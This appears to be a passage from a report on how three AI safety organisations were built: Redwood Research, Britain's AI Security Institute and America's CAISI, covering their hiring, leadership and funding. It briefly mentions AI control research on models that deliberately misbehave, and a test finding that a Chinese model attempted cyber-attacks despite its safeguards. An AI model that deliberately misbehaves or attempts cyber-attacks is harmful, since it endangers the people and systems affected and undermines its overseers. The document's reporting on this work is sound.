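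Shlegeris thinks two other people, Ethan Perez and Rohin Shah, could have made the larger Redwood work. He had talked seriously with both about jobs, but Perez went to Anthropic and Shah stayed at Google DeepMind. Both had strong views about how to do research, and Shlegeris believes Perez would have pushed for quicker, smaller projects. Greenblatt was less sure, and warned him not to assume that Perez would have known in 2022 what he had learned by 2025. A senior hire would also have needed the authority to overrule the founders at times, which would have depended on the founders as much as on the recruit.

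Redwood's standing had improved by 2025 and 2026. Its *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems* credits the group with introducing "AI control", the study of how to limit the harm from models that deliberately misbehave. Redwood also reports on its blog that AI companies and other researchers have built on the work. Both accounts are Redwood's own, but the International Conference on Machine Learning did select its main paper on AI control for a talk.

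Redwood's leaders remained cautious, perhaps partly because of its early expansion. In mid-2025 they planned to grow again, but Shlegeris did not feel confident enough to urge the Anthropic researchers he most wanted to hire to leave their jobs for Redwood. He also worried about spending $1 million on a dataset that he might get for half the price with more effort. Greenblatt wondered whether Redwood had overcorrected and become too reluctant to try ambitious research.

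### First-year operations and the order of hires

Operations covers the work that lets researchers do research, such as accounts, contracts, recruitment and office management. An operations specialist who has spent 12 years setting up young nonprofits in other fields, and is now learning about AI safety, describes four common mistakes of the first year:

- having no board, basic policies or agreed way to make decisions until a dispute or a funder forces the issue
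- putting off legal and financial groundwork, such as data protection and rules against money laundering
- having no regular routine for coordinating work, so that everything has to go through the founder
- hiring to fill the most visible gap instead of the one that holds the organisation back most

The specialist gives no examples from AI safety, and people who build operations for a living have a reason to think operations important. But some of what the specialist says fits the two organisations. Thomas partly blamed Redwood's low output on poor organisational structure and management. The Future of Humanity Institute managed with few planning meetings when it had four people but struggled when it had 40. Its host supplied plenty of formal rules, but it lacked an internal structure of its own.

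When a researcher runs a new group, the specialist's advice is often to hire someone for operations early, so that the founder can go back to research. Whether that should come before another researcher depends on how much time the founder would recover. Suppose the founder spends a fraction *f* of the week on operations, and each extra researcher would take up a further fraction *g*. If the founder's research is worth *v* times a new recruit's, an operations manager who takes over all this work adds *fv*, while a new researcher adds 1 − *gv*. The operations manager should come first if

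$$v(f + g) > 1$$

If *f* is 0.4 and *g* is 0.1, the founder's research must be worth more than twice the recruit's. If *f* is 0.6, a ratio of about 1.4 is enough. The formula ignores salaries and the time the founder would spend managing an operations manager. It also leaves out the harm from a serious legal or financial mistake, which could justify hiring an operations person even when a researcher would add more research value. A group that needs only a day or two of operations work each week could pay a part-time specialist instead.

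Sandberg's experience is a reason to hire curious people for operations. He says operations staff need to understand what the organisation is trying to do, and that most of the really successful ones at the institute joined its research discussions and helped to write papers.

Redwood's early years also suggest hiring experienced researchers before many junior ones. The critics said that Redwood brought in 30 to 50 junior people for one temporary programme, and that many of their projects had too little guidance. Suppose supervising one junior researcher takes 10% of an experienced person's week. If two experienced people supervised ten juniors, each would spend half the week on supervision. Hiring another experienced person would reduce that to a third of the week, while hiring ten more juniors instead would leave the first two no time for their own research.

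Experienced researchers are scarce, so a new group may have to wait to hire one. In the meantime it can keep its projects short and its staff small, as Shlegeris wishes Redwood had done. This is easier for a nonprofit with a flexible grant than for a government unit, which may have to spend its budget by the end of the financial year.

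## The UK AI Security Institute: recruiting researchers into a ministry

In June 2023 the technology investor Ian Hogarth became chair of a new AI taskforce inside Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Only one of the department's roughly 1,500 civil servants was a researcher who had worked on the most advanced AI models. Nitarshan Rajkumar had three years' experience and had paused his doctorate that April to join. Hogarth praised him in the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) and wrote that they needed more people like him.

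The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. It tests advanced AI models, sometimes before their release, for abilities such as helping people make biological weapons or break into computer networks.

AISI's start owed a lot to Rishi Sunak, then prime minister. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) describes how Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May 2023 and got each of them to promise the government early access to new models. The taskforce was about a month old, so the promise came before nearly all the researchers who would use that access had joined.

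### Fifty years of experience in eleven weeks

Eleven weeks after Hogarth arrived, the taskforce said its researchers had over 50 years of combined experience at the frontier of AI. The department had started with three years, all of them Rajkumar's, so its expertise had grown about 17-fold on this measure. Seven weeks later, at the end of October, *Frontier AI Taskforce* (Hogarth, 2023) put the total at 150 years.

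The figures show that a ministry could quickly hire a kind of specialist it had almost entirely lacked, but they give less information about who those people were. A total of 50 years' experience could mean one professor with 20 years and ten recent graduates with three years each, or ten people with five years each. A part-time academic's years presumably count in full. Large language models were only about five years old in 2023, so anyone with much more experience than that was counting earlier work on machine learning, which may not have taught them how to test a chatbot for dangerous knowledge.

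Hogarth also wrote in his October summary that the research team's capacity had tripled. If he meant the number of people, then headcount grew in line with the team's combined experience, which rose from 50 to 150 years. The newcomers were therefore about as experienced on average as the first recruits, which would suggest that hiring standards had not fallen. But the first report measured capacity in years of experience, so he may have been referring only to that rise.

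A headcount is more useful. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (May 2024) gave a total of more than 30 technical researchers. If the team had fewer than 30 members in October 2023, they must have averaged more than five years' experience each.

### What the first leaders brought

Yarin Gal joined as research director from Oxford, where he led a machine-learning group and remained an associate professor. David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge, helped plan the research programme before the AI safety summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. He brought knowledge of alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Some other experts came on secondment, including the two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, who joined to help design tests of AI's social effects.

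The first director, Oliver Ilott, was a civil servant who had been running the prime minister's domestic private office. Before that, he led the Cabinet Office's COVID strategy team in the first year of the pandemic. Hogarth valued his record of recruiting strong teams and compared his energy to that of General Groves, the army officer who ran the Manhattan Project.

Two early hires later took over much of the technical leadership. Jade Leung joined in October 2023 and was chief technology officer by May 2024. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind in December 2023, started at AISI as a research director in April 2024 and later became its chief scientist.

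Ilott, who was in place at AISI within three months of Hogarth's arrival, may have mattered as much as any of the researchers. A new unit needs budgets, computers and permission to hire, and he knew the people who could grant them. The Future of Humanity Institute had nobody like him when its relations with Oxford went wrong, which Sandberg later regretted.

### Why researchers came

The taskforce's second progress report said the hardest part of building the team was persuading leading researchers to join (quoted in Computer Weekly, *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive*). Pay in machine learning had risen steeply, and the prestige of leading AI organisations and the chance to learn there also drew researchers.

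The taskforce could do little about pay, but well-known colleagues could give researchers some prestige and people to learn from. It therefore publicised its recruits and advisers early. Its advisory board included Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Paul Christiano, who had run OpenAI's team for aligning language models.

It is hard to tell how many people came because of these names. Irving speaks warmly of his colleagues, but the reasons he gives in *Reflections on AISI* for joining have more to do with AISI's place in government than with who already worked there. He thought that AI safety research was progressing too slowly, that AI developers and the rest of society needed more help to coordinate, and that governments had a large part to play. He expected to give up most of his own safety research for policy advice, and was later glad to be wrong.

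Younger researchers may care more about whom they will learn from, and Irving mentions mentoring by experienced research leaders when he encourages them to apply. Xander Davies, who leads the team that tries to break through models' safeguards, came from Harvard and chose AISI over a technology job in San Francisco. The reputation of the first staff probably helped to attract people like him. The chance to test unreleased models may also have helped, since few employers outside the AI companies could offer it.

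### Hiring without open competition

The taskforce followed the same rules as its department on spending, conflicts of interest and the jobs staff may take after leaving, although Hogarth called it a start-up inside government. Civil service posts also normally require fair and open competition. In 2024 AISI asked the Civil Service Commission, which regulates appointments, for help with this requirement. The people AISI wanted to hire were used to starting work about a week after applying.

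The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains the solution. The law lets the Commission exempt an appointment from open competition if the needs of the civil service justify it. AISI's department argued that the team had to start work urgently and that the rest of government lacked the necessary skills. The Commission then tried out "class approvals", which exempt a defined type of role instead of a particular appointment. AISI could hire a few people under each approval, with several safeguards:

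- The role had to fall within agreed limits.
- Candidates had to pass several technical and behavioural interviews.
- AISI had to report regularly to the Commission, which checked that it was keeping to the conditions.
- The Commission publishes every exception it approves at Pay Band 2 and above.

After the first trial, the Commission let the department make more exempt appointments. It has since extended the approach to other organisations, so AISI's early difficulties in hiring changed how other parts of government recruit.

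Class approvals can't explain how AISI found its first researchers, because those researchers arrived in 2023. The Commission is also describing its own scheme, and gives no figures for how many people joined this way or how well they did. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) praises AISI for attracting top technical talent to government despite lower salaries, but the evidence it links to is the Commission's article.

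The interviews probably preserve much of the benefit of open competition. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* reports a concern that name-blind recruitment and standard panels can make rare technical skills harder to spot. Hiding names reduces some of the favouritism that Rivera found, but it also makes a researcher's published work harder to consider. Several technical interviews with planned and scored questions could be fairer than an informal chat and more informative than a standard civil service panel.

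The greater risk is that the exemption narrows the field of candidates to people the staff already know. Some of the first recruits came from Microsoft and DeepMind, and others from the AI safety groups Redwood, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the Center for AI Safety. Redwood and the Center for AI Safety also worked with the taskforce as outside organisations, as did ARC Evals, which began inside the nonprofit Christiano had co-founded. A few connected groups thus supplied staff, partners and an adviser, and they could easily have shared blind spots.

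Some of this was unavoidable, as few other people in 2023 knew how to test a model for dangerous abilities. The taskforce also drew on a wider range of people from the start. It brought in the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits, and its advisory board included a family doctor and the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. AISI still advertises posts, and its *Careers* page invites anyone interested to apply. People its staff don't know can therefore be hired, although slow security clearance remains an obstacle for those who have not lived in Britain for long.

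The Commission describes exceptions as a way to get specialist skills "for a fixed period". This should make quick hiring less risky, for the same reason that short contracts let Bostrom take a chance on unusual candidates. It also means some of the turnover at AISI is people leaving when their fixed terms end.

### Pay, and Hogarth's stake in Anthropic

*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026, reprinted from the New York Times) reports that AISI staff other than senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year, or about $195,000. An AISI advert copied on Jobs Radar says that most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000. This pay combines a base salary and a "technical allowance", and the post is not covered by the government's usual pay framework for digital specialists. The employer pays a pension contribution of almost 29% on the base salary only.

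This ceiling is within the range Redwood paid its junior and mid-level research engineers, so AISI can roughly compete with a well-funded nonprofit. It can't compete with AI companies on pay, and many of its staff have turned down multimillion-dollar packages. Some of them describe their time in government as a "tour of duty", which suggests they expect to leave.

Hogarth made a different financial sacrifice. An early investor in Anthropic, one of the companies whose models AISI tests, he sold his stake after becoming chair to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023. By May 2026 it looked likely to reach $900 billion, about 225 times as much, though his holding would have grown less because the company issued new shares.

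The sale probably helped AISI gain the trust of other companies. OpenAI and Google would have had good reason to withhold unreleased models from a body whose chair owned part of a competitor. The sale may also have made it easier to ask recruits to accept lower pay, though there is no direct evidence for this.

### Who left and who stayed

| Person | First role | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth | Chair from June 2023 | Still chair in May 2026 |
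| Nitarshan Rajkumar | The department's only frontier AI researcher | Left in August 2024 |
| Oliver Ilott | First director, 2023 | Promoted within the department in 2025; chosen in August 2026 to lead a new AI Taskforce |
| Jade Leung | Joined in October 2023, then chief technology officer | Vice-chair from autumn 2026 |
| Geoffrey Irving | Research director from April 2024 | Left in 2026, with an advisory role |
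| Henry de Zoete | Government adviser who helped to set up AISI | Director from August 2026 |

UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* reports Rajkumar's departure. He took credit for helping to create the institute, the Bletchley summit and a national computing facility for AI research, and Hogarth agreed he had done an extraordinary amount to make the institute happen.

Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, replaced Ilott as interim director in 2025. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* took the appointment as a sign that AISI would concentrate on national security. Ilott became interim director general for AI in the department that housed AISI, and by June 2026 he was briefing prospective applicants for his old job. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reports his subsequent appointment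 to lead a new unit in the prime minister's office. This taskforce is separate from the one that became AISI.

De Zoete's appointment brought him back to AISI. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* describes him as a long-standing government adviser on technology who had played a key role in setting up the institute. He had also founded a company that went through Y Combinator's start-up programme. Beaumont returned to GCHQ. At about the same time, Nate Burnikell, who had worked in AISI's host department, became chief strategy officer.

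Leung then gave up her full-time roles at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) credits her with helping to build AISI's technical research. Irving had left for family reasons, to return to the San Francisco Bay Area and start an alignment research nonprofit.

AISI has had three directors in three years, including an interim who served for about eleven months. In October 2026 it was inviting experienced researchers to express interest in becoming research directors. Anyone who became director that summer was expected to stay for at least three years, but *Director AISI*, its advert for the post, says this is not binding.

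Turnover among ordinary researchers probably matters more for AISI's working habits. If a third of them left each year, about 13 of the 30 or so who were there in May 2024 would have remained two years later, in a technical staff of more than 100. Nearly nine in ten of that staff would have joined after AISI's first year.

Counts of AISI's staff differ because some cover only part of the organisation. The Star's figure of roughly 100 employees is close to the number of technical staff. According to the advert, AISI has about 200 staff, over 100 of them technical. The others work on policy, operations, delivery and national security. The total of 250 has no clear source, but it might include secondees or unfilled posts.

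### What survived new governments and a new name

Labour replaced Sunak's Conservative government in July 2024. Keir Starmer was prime minister until 2026, when Andy Burnham succeeded him. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had housed AISI from the start, no longer exists.

AISI was already working on security before its name changed from "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025, although the new name looked like a change of purpose. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, published when the institute began, said both safety and security were within its scope. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025), then the secretary of state responsible for AISI, said the new name better reflected its focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and serious crime. AISI was already testing models for several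 of these risks in April 2024.

AISI has therefore kept its main research topics, but they were part of its mandate. Any competent team with the same instructions would probably have tested whether models could help people with weapons and hacking.

AISI's way of working is a slightly better candidate for a founder effect. In May 2024 it released Inspect, its software for testing models, free for anyone to use. By November 2026 other countries' safety institutes and independent testers were using it too. A more cautious group of civil servants might have kept such a tool private, and Hogarth wasn't sure how common it was for governments to release software like this. However, Inspect lasts partly because other organisations have come to rely on it, and that reliance no longer depends much on AISI's culture.

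AISI also continued to see itself as a start-up after the first change of government. *Our First Year*, by Ilott and Leung, described it as "a cutting-edge start-up in government" in November 2024, four months after Labour came to power. By June 2026, the advert for a director put more emphasis on governance, assurance and careful management. Adverts for directors in most of the civil service would use similar language, but an organisation of 200 people also needs more formal management than one of 30.

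Alignment may be the area of AISI's research that depended most on an early hire. A government unit with "security" in its name could easily have left alignment to universities and AI companies. Irving first worked mainly on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, and moved towards alignment as the institute grew. AISI later launched a fund that has awarded more than £27 million to over 60 outside teams for alignment research.

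In October 2026, after Irving had announced his departure, the AI Security Institute (AISI) was still recruiting for its alignment team. If the alignment work continues for several years under people who never worked with him, that would be good evidence of a founder effect. However, he still advises AISI, and Krueger's early role suggests that the institute might have worked on alignment even without Irving.

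The early leaders are still too influential for a clear test of most of AISI's other traits, as at Redwood. Hogarth was still chair in 2026, Ilott had been promoted to a post above his successor, and de Zoete had returned as director. Leung had advised the prime minister while she was still chief technology officer.

### Did good results earn more freedom?

Irving says that friction with the rest of government has decreased in many ways over time, and that when a team uses its freedom to do things differently and gets results, people tend to give it more freedom. Strong early hires could therefore matter long after they leave, because their successors would inherit the freedoms they had won.

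The class approvals fit this fairly well. AISI began with permission for a few exempt appointments, used it responsibly and received permission for more. The Commission calls this "earned autonomy". But in the Commission's account, AISI earned it by reporting regularly and accepting scrutiny, which is different from doing excellent research. If so, the civil servants who ran AISI's processes deserve at least as much credit as the scientists.

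Money made AISI's early results easier to achieve, though it doesn't fully explain them. AISI started with £100 million, and by 2026 the government had committed £360 million, while its American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million that year. The first £100 million came before AISI had any results, so it can't have been a reward for good work. The increase may have been, or ministers may have become more worried about AI.

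Salaries would have used only a small part of this money. At the £145,000 ceiling, 100 technical staff would cost £14.5 million a year. Three years of that is about 12% of £360 million. AISI could have afforded to pay its researchers much more, so civil service norms seem to have limited pay more than its budget did. The large budget doesn't fully explain why the researchers came, although it paid for other things they wanted, such as computing power.

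Access to models also began as a political achievement, since Sunak secured the companies' promise before the team existed. Later access may have depended more on AISI's own reputation. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 and withheld it from the public, AISI was the only government body outside the United States that could test it. AISI published its findings six days later, and security experts cited them widely. No law obliged Anthropic to choose AISI, and several other countries had similar institutes by then. The competence of AISI's staff is a plausible reason for the choice, but so is Britain's close security relationship with the United States.

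Political backing is the hardest explanation to separate from the influence of the staff. Prime ministers from two parties have supported AISI. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) said that Burnham had given him a seat at the cabinet table as AI minister. In November 2026, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) sent their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, and Burnham read parts of it aloud to MPs the day after it arrived. The transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) shows that he used the letter to support his view that the country needed a new conversation about AI.

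AISI's early leaders helped create this support. Ilott had come from the prime minister's office, and Leung advised Starmer and then Burnham. Politicians also had their own reason to listen, because the models were becoming much more capable. Irving's explanation seems right about AISI's freedom to hire, which is documented as having been tried and then expanded. It is less convincing for AISI's budget and its original access to models, because both came first.

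### Dependence on the companies' goodwill

AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. In 2023 the government asked companies for their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Having the weights would have allowed deeper inspection, but the companies refused to consider handing them over. Officials dropped the request once it was clear they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface. They privately admitted that asking had been a mistake and concluded that keeping the companies friendly was more important.

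The two sides then agreed that the companies would not keep logs of AISI's tests or make individual testers identify themselves, and that AISI would not type classified information into the models. For example, its staff could ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one, since a model that can give expert help with a harmless virus can probably help with a dangerous one too.

This cautious attitude to the companies lasted beyond AISI's first months. In January 2025 Irving told TIME that AISI wanted to preserve its relationships with them, and that this was hard to avoid in a purely voluntary system. The caution probably isn't a founder effect, because a completely different team would have had the same reason to avoid offending the companies.

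Critics can also point out that AISI often doesn't publish its results or reveal whether a company acted on them, and that its researchers don't learn how companies trained the leading models. Irving himself said in 2025 that tests could find dangers but not rule them out. AISI's staff would answer that governments can't regulate these systems well without people who understand them.

In September 2026 AISI lost some of its access for reasons unrelated to its staff. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. It wanted to make sure American systems were secure first, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined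 to submit a model.

Access returned after 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) presents the reversal as a softening of the American attitude to international work on AI safety. AISI's reputation may have helped British ministers argue their case, but that is a guess. AISI's staff and budget stayed roughly the same while its access changed, which shows that a team good enough to win over officials in London still had no power over a decision made in Washington.

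A law could make AISI less dependent on such decisions, though it would be hard to enforce against companies based abroad. Ilott and Leung wrote in 2024 that the Labour government planned to put AISI on a statutory footing. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found that Britain still had no legislative framework for the safety of the most advanced AI. The committee said that voluntary cooperation and access to talent had made AISI's work possible, and that both needed protection.

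## The US AI Safety Institute and its successors: appointments and reputation

The US Department of Commerce announced an AI safety institute in November 2023, during the Bletchley summit and in the same week that President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. The institute was based at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce agency that specialises in measurement and technical standards. Donald Trump's administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

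### Seven leaders and $10 million

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) lists the institute's tasks as evaluating the most advanced AI models, developing standards for testing them and for authenticating AI-generated content, and giving researchers places to run tests. The institute was based on Biden's executive order rather than a statute, so a later president could change its purpose without congressional approval.

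In March 2024 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, announced up to $10 million to set up the institute, less than a tenth of what Britain's taskforce had started with.

The first two leaders came from inside government. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, from February 2024, names Elizabeth Kelly as director. She was a White House economic adviser and had worked on President Biden's executive order on AI. Elham Tabassi, the chief technology officer, had led NIST's work on a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. The department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* lists five more leaders added in April.

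| Leader | Role | Came from |
|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director | White House National Economic Council |
| Elham Tabassi | Chief technology officer | NIST |
| Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety | Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit he founded |
| Adam Russell | Chief vision officer | University of Southern California |
| Mara Quintero Campbell | Acting chief operating officer and chief of staff | Economic Development Administration, part of Commerce |
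| Rob Reich | Senior adviser | Stanford University |
| Mark Latonero | Head of international engagement | White House Office of Science and Technology Policy |

Four of the seven had come from other federal posts, so they knew how to get things done in Washington. Christiano was the only one whose official biography mentioned training or testing advanced AI models. At OpenAI he had pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He had also started one of the first outside projects to test companies' models. At the institute, his job was to design and run tests for abilities that could threaten national security.

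### The reported revolt over Paul Christiano

In March 2024, before Commerce announced Christiano's appointment, the technology news site VentureBeat reported that NIST staff and scientists had threatened to resign over it. They objected to his links with effective altruism, the movement for doing the most good, and longtermism, the view that humanity's long-term future should take priority. Staff reportedly feared that these links would compromise the institute's objectivity.

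One source said that the department had rushed Christiano through the hiring process and that nobody had known about it until that day. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, had supposedly chosen him herself, although the post was not political.

NIST had good reason to worry about appearing biased, because its influence through voluntary frameworks depends on companies' trust. An employee who thought effective altruists exaggerated the risk of an AI catastrophe might fear that companies would start to see NIST's measurements as advocacy.

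The evidence for a revolt is thin, however. VentureBeat relied on two anonymous sources and did not say whether either worked at NIST, though sources inside the agency would have had reason to hide that. It also did not say how many people had threatened to resign, and it published before hearing back from Raimondo, Kelly or Christiano. It had already run articles about a "widening web" of effective altruists in AI policy, which may have made it more inclined to see a hiring dispute as a dispute about effective altruism.

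Some discontent is still likely, because the institute's openness was already in question. In December 2023, House Science Committee members from both parties criticised NIST for failing to announce a competition for research grants connected with the institute. One possible recipient was RAND, a think tank with its own ties to effective altruism. Suspicion about such ties therefore began before most of the institute's leadership team had arrived.

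Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy nonprofit, supported Christiano's appointment. Biden's order asked NIST to work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, among others, and Kaushik called Christiano "extremely qualified" for this work. He also said the order's tight deadlines required quick hiring.

Nothing in Christiano's official biography concerns weapons, though. His expertise was in finding out what a model can do. The institute would have had to find a different kind of specialist to judge whether a model's answers would really help someone build a weapon.

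Kaushik told VentureBeat that he understood the scientists' apprehension too, because NIST had always done careful, well-grounded measurement and was now supposed to test for hypothetical risks. He hoped Raimondo would reconsider an appointment if it made NIST's best scientists quit.

Raimondo went ahead with Christiano's appointment. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* dates the announcement to 16 April 2024 and quotes the agency's director welcoming all five newcomers. No public report appears to have named anyone who resigned over Christiano. Very few people may have threatened to resign, those who did may have changed their minds once they met him, or someone may have left quietly.

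Christiano was still associated with AI doom after the dispute. The day after the announcement, SiliconANGLE (2024) introduced the other four members by their jobs, but Christiano as the one whom people had called a former "AI doomer", someone who expects AI to end in disaster. His later estimates are less extreme than the label suggests. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three years.

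### A new president and a new name

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and Kelly left the following month. Journalists reported at the time that NIST was preparing to dismiss hundreds of probationary employees. American civil servants usually spend their first year or two on probation, with little protection against dismissal, so nearly everyone the institute had recruited from outside government was at risk. It isn't clear how many people the institute lost.

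The institute became CAISI in June. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, quotes the explanation of Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary. Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had gone on "under the guise of national security", and promised that innovators would no longer face such limits. He did not complain about the staff, and he kept a large part of their work, since CAISI would still check that commercial AI systems were secure.

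The Next Web's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* calls the renaming "more than cosmetic" because it signalled a preference for light regulation. The agency's daily work seems to have changed less than its name. In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* cited two people familiar with CAISI who said it was still testing and researching advanced models, as it had under Biden.

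Its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic also continued. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI had renegotiated them to reflect Lutnick's instructions and Trump's AI Action Plan. The plan also gave CAISI the task of examining Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation that found security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

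Christiano, the most controversial of the first leaders, stayed through all of this. In July 2026 Transformer still described him as head of AI safety, and wrote that many people thought CAISI had some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety groups, so the publication may be inclined to view people who work on AI safety favourably.

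His position since then is uncertain. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, announced that he was joining its board and described him as a current senior adviser at CAISI. A month earlier, the CNN reporter Gold had called this a previous job in *‘It feels like early COVID’*. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, also described his work at the institute as in the past.

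Christiano may still hold the title, but he has agreed to stay out of all model evaluations and everything to do with OpenAI, which rules out most of the work he joined to do. Little public information is available about how many of the other early technical staff remain. Gold put the total staff at roughly 30 in August 2026.

### Burns and Fall

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct CAISI, but he left within days. According to MeriTalk's summary of a Washington Post report, officials asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic.

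The Commerce Department gave Mitchell a different account, saying it had picked someone else while Burns was still in the process of joining. An official thanked him for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

Some of this conflict may be a matter of wording. Transformer says the White House removed Burns four days into the job, when a new employee could easily still be doing paperwork. The more important disagreement is about who made the decision and why. Commerce gave no reason, and its statement was not a reply to the Post's article, which came out a day later.

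The Post's explanation is more convincing. Anthropic had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, had declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Commerce had just picked Burns, and his qualifications could not have changed in four days. But Transformer attributes the removal only "in part" to hostility towards Anthropic, so there may have been other reasons.

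There was also a reasonable argument against Burns, who would have overseen tests of models from both Anthropic, his former employer, and its competitors. A competitor might have hesitated to hand over an unreleased model, as it might have in Britain if Ian Hogarth had kept his shares in Anthropic. If this was the concern, Commerce could have said so and asked Burns to stay out of decisions about Anthropic.

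His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after about three months. Axios' *Scoop* reported that a Commerce official said Fall's appointment had always been temporary. The department had not mentioned this in April, when its spokesman told Mitchell that Fall would bring the scientific leadership CAISI needed.

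In support of the official's account, Arvind Raman, the new director of NIST, had reportedly spent several weeks reviewing candidates by the time Fall's resignation became public. Raman had taken office only 20 days earlier, so he must have begun almost at once. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that he then also became CAISI's acting director.

| Person | Earlier work | Time in charge |
|---|---|---|
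| Elizabeth Kelly | White House adviser under Biden | February 2024 to February 2025 |
| Collin Burns | Researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic | Four days in April 2026, by most accounts |
| Chris Fall | Energy official in Trump's first term | Late April to July 2026 |
| Arvind Raman (acting) | Dean of engineering at Purdue University | From July 2026 |

In July the department expected to name a permanent director within weeks. Nearly 16 weeks later it had still not named one, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November.

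### Testing without publishing

CAISI lost much of its ability to communicate publicly while it was changing directors. On 5 May 2026 it announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would let it test models before release. The announcement disappeared from its website a few days later. Gold's sources said the White House had asked for its removal because it would conflict with an executive order Trump was about to sign. The White House also told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and to stay away from meetings with other agencies.

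Trump signed the order on 2 June, directing the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyber-attacks. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Wall Street Journal reported a week later that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government implemented the order.

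Despite the pause, NIST's website carried a joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, a powerful Chinese model, in July. It found that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyber-attacks. But the public could no longer rely on CAISI to announce its own conclusions. When Commerce restricted two of Anthropic's models in June, Anthropic, rather than CAISI, announced CAISI's opinion of their safeguards, calling them "extraordinarily strong". A testing body's reputation for independence will suffer if people learn its findings from the companies it tests.

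CAISI also had little influence on those restrictions. Its staff appear to have tested one of the models days before the government took it offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. But Transformer describes the outcome as the result of a contest between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, in which the test results counted for little. Nobody in the government or the companies is legally required to follow CAISI's advice.

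Members of both parties objected to the halt in publishing. In June the Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House that NIST's experts had become a trusted resource for American AI companies. He asked the administration to let CAISI work alongside the NSA and publish its research where possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026).

In August the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna wrote to Lutnick asking him to justify the removal of Burns and the loss of Fall (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He also complained that CAISI had stopped reporting on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Trump's own plan had given CAISI that task.

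Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that by November, officials at the renamed unit had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the AI industry. Others think a closer connection to the president could bring the unit more attention and money.

It needs money. Its budget is $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press, the same as the sum announced in 2024 and about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer's figure of about $15 million for 2026 includes half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. For a staff of 30, $15 million is about $500,000 a person, which has to pay for computing and offices as well as salaries.

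### Did the first appointments mark the unit as one camp's?

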